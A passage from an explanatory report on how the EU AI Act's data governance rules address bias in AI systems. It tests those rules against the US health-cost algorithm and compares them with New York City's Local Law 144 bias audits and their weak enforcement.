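5. The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The developer's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

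Article 4a extends the permission to more organisations. The old article covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. The new one also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and both the providers and the users of other AI systems and models. A hospital could now test software it had bought, and the maker of an image generator could check its pictures by ethnicity. The newly covered organisations must meet the same six conditions and be looking for the serious kinds of bias described in clause (f), though the article explicitly does not oblige them to look.

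The permission already applies, so developers can test their systems before the high-risk duties begin. But two of the conditions may make testing harder. An outside auditor who needs to see patients' ethnicity cannot receive the data under this permission, although researchers may have a separate legal basis. And a developer who deletes the data after fixing a bias may need them again if the bias returns in a later version of the model. The permission also doesn't help when nobody recorded the information. A developer could ask volunteers for it, but the volunteers might differ from the people the system will be used on.

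James Davenport, who leads the European working group on data standards, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) why the group was not standardising the old permission. He wrote that it was an optional power and that the committee lacked precedents and expertise. In particular, the committee did not know how to standardise terms such as "strictly necessary". The Omnibus kept that phrase, so a cautious company may still decide it is safer not to check.

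### Feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, includes a duty to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which a system's biased output could influence its future input. This duty applies only to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release.

A company could avoid this duty by selling a fixed model and releasing a retrained version every year, but the same feedback loop would occur. Article 10 partly covers this case, because the new version's training data must meet clause (f), which singles out cases where output influences later input. Clause (b) would also help, since a developer who had to record where recruiters' choices came from should discover that the recruiters had seen the software's recommendations before choosing.

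*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that feedback loops can also change the data a model encounters. A good result on the original test data may then no longer indicate how well the system works, so a developer has to keep testing it on new data.

### What general-purpose models must disclose

Article 10 does not apply to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, unless someone builds them into a high-risk system. Their developers have disclosure duties under Article 53, which began on 2 August 2025. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, including where the data came from, how they selected them and, where applicable, how they looked for bias. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

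Researchers need much more than a summary of sources to measure amplification. Seshadri and colleagues could not have used a list of websites to find what share of the training pictures captioned "engineer" showed women.

A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It takes on the duties in Article 10, although it may know little about the chatbot's training data. Under the Omnibus, the original developer must help by supplying documentation and disclosing known limitations, unless it has clearly stated in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

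### The health-cost algorithm, clause by clause

The American algorithm that used cost to measure medical need is a good test of these rules. In Europe, a similar system would be high-risk if a public authority used it to decide who was eligible for health care. If a private hospital used it, it might instead be covered as a medical device. The table assumes that Article 10 applied when the developer built the algorithm.

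| Clause | What the developer would have had to consider | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a), design choices | Choosing cost as the label | Passes, since there were sensible reasons |
| 10(2)(b), origin | Claims that insurers collected to pay bills | A warning sign |
| 10(2)(c), preparation | Cleaning and combining the claims | Passes |
| 10(2)(d), assumptions | That cost measures medical need | Exposes the fault, if somebody questions it |
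| 10(2)(e), suitability | Plenty of records, but of spending | Depends on the answer to (d) |
| 10(2)(f), bias | Differences between Black and white patients | Depends on what the developer compares |
| 10(2)(g), remedies | A different label | Needed only if (f) reveals the problem |
| 10(2)(h), gaps | Care that patients needed but did not get | Could expose the fault |
| 10(3), quality | Accurate records for both groups | Passes |
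| 10(4), place of use | American claims for American hospitals | Passes |
| 15(4), feedback loops | Whether the system continues to learn | Does not apply to a fixed model |

Clause (d) would have been the most likely to expose the problem, because it would have made the developer write down that future cost was being used as a measure of medical need. A doctor or nurse might then have pointed out that some sick patients get little care. But the clause does not expressly require evidence for an assumption, and this one looked reasonable.

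The quality requirements in Article 10(3) would not have ruled out the algorithm, because even a perfectly accurate and representative set of health insurance claims records how much was spent on patients rather than how much care they needed.

The bias examination could have missed the problem, because the usual checks on calibration and selection rates would not have revealed it. To find it, the developer would have had to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. In Europe, that comparison would use data on ethnicity, so it would have to meet the conditions of Article 4a.

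The seller's defence that the model predicted cost as designed might also matter, because under Article 10 the data must suit the system's intended purpose. A developer who sold the software only for budgeting could argue that cost was the right label. However, the Act's definition of intended purpose includes uses described in the provider's instructions and sales material. If a brochure recommended the software for choosing patients, the developer would have to show that the data suited that use. A hospital that decided on its own to choose patients with budgeting software could itself become the provider.

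### What counts as representative

Critics can fairly object that "sufficiently representative" has no fixed measure. In a hypothetical example, a group makes up 5% of the population, and a developer tests a system on 1,000 people. The system is wrong about 10% of the people in each group.

| Composition of the test set | People from the smaller group | Plausible range for that group's error rate |
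|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the population | 50 | 4% to 21% |
| Half from each group | 500 | 8% to 13% |

The first test set matches the population but can't show whether the smaller group's error rate is twice as high as everyone else's. The second is much better for that comparison, though its makeup is very different from the population's. Article 10(3) allows both, because a combination of datasets can meet the requirement. A developer could estimate overall accuracy on the first set and compare the groups on the second. The vague wording is partly an advantage, since a rule requiring every dataset to match the population would have ruled out the balanced set of portraits in Gender Shades.

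A small company needs to know when it has done enough to comply with the law, and technical standards are supposed to make that clear. The European Commission has asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, including one on datasets. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

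The two standards that matter most here appear to be unfinished. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* describes a draft with measures of how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is. A companion draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias, and a 2026 list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still shows it as under development. In June 2025 Davenport was asking for help with its section on how to measure bias. The Luxembourg list also shows that a quality management standard, EN 18286, was published in 2026. The Estonian standards body EVS calls it the first harmonised European standard for the AI Act. It covers how a company organises and documents its work, so it can't be used to decide whether 50 people from a group are enough in a dataset.

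Even finished standards will involve value choices, made mostly by unelected technical experts. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) discusses the limits of European standards bodies in making such choices.

### Good data and a skewed model

Another objection is that a developer could satisfy Article 10 and still produce a skewed model. For example, work on the data alone would not have revealed the badly placed threshold in the COCO classifier.

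This is a good argument against relying on Article 10 alone, but other parts of the Act deal with the finished system. Article 9 requires developers to test the system before release against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions to state how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups. A seller of face-analysis software who followed these rules would find it harder to publish only an overall accuracy figure.

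None of these articles requires developers to measure amplification or sets a limit on it. Developers choose their own measures and could choose overall accuracy, which hid the problem that Gender Shades found. The bias standard could fix this by requiring developers to compare a model's output with its training data, at least where the training data are a sensible baseline.

### New York City's audits of outcomes

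New York City took almost the opposite approach with Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits cover only race and gender, and they examine the tool's outputs, not its training data.

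For a tool that selects or rejects people, the main calculation is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool recommends 20% of men and 5% of women, the ratio for women is 0.25. The law requires the employer to publish this number but does not set a minimum.

An audit like this would probably have exposed Amazon's tool if it consistently rated women lower, whatever the cause. It could also reveal a skew caused by a bad threshold, which a review of the data would miss. But it would have misjudged the health algorithm, which automatically selected Black patients about 1.6 times as often as white patients. The audit would have reported an impact ratio of about 0.63 for white patients, even though Black patients were getting too few places. Because outcome audits and data reviews detect different faults, a careful regulator would want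 both.

Enforcement has been the law's main weakness. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for enforcing it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's verdict that enforcement was "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team found 17 possible violations in a review of 32 companies, where the agency had found one.

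Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency also handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and did little to look for violations itself. The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. European authorities will have a harder job because they must judge whether a developer's assumptions were reasonable as well as whether the paperwork exists.
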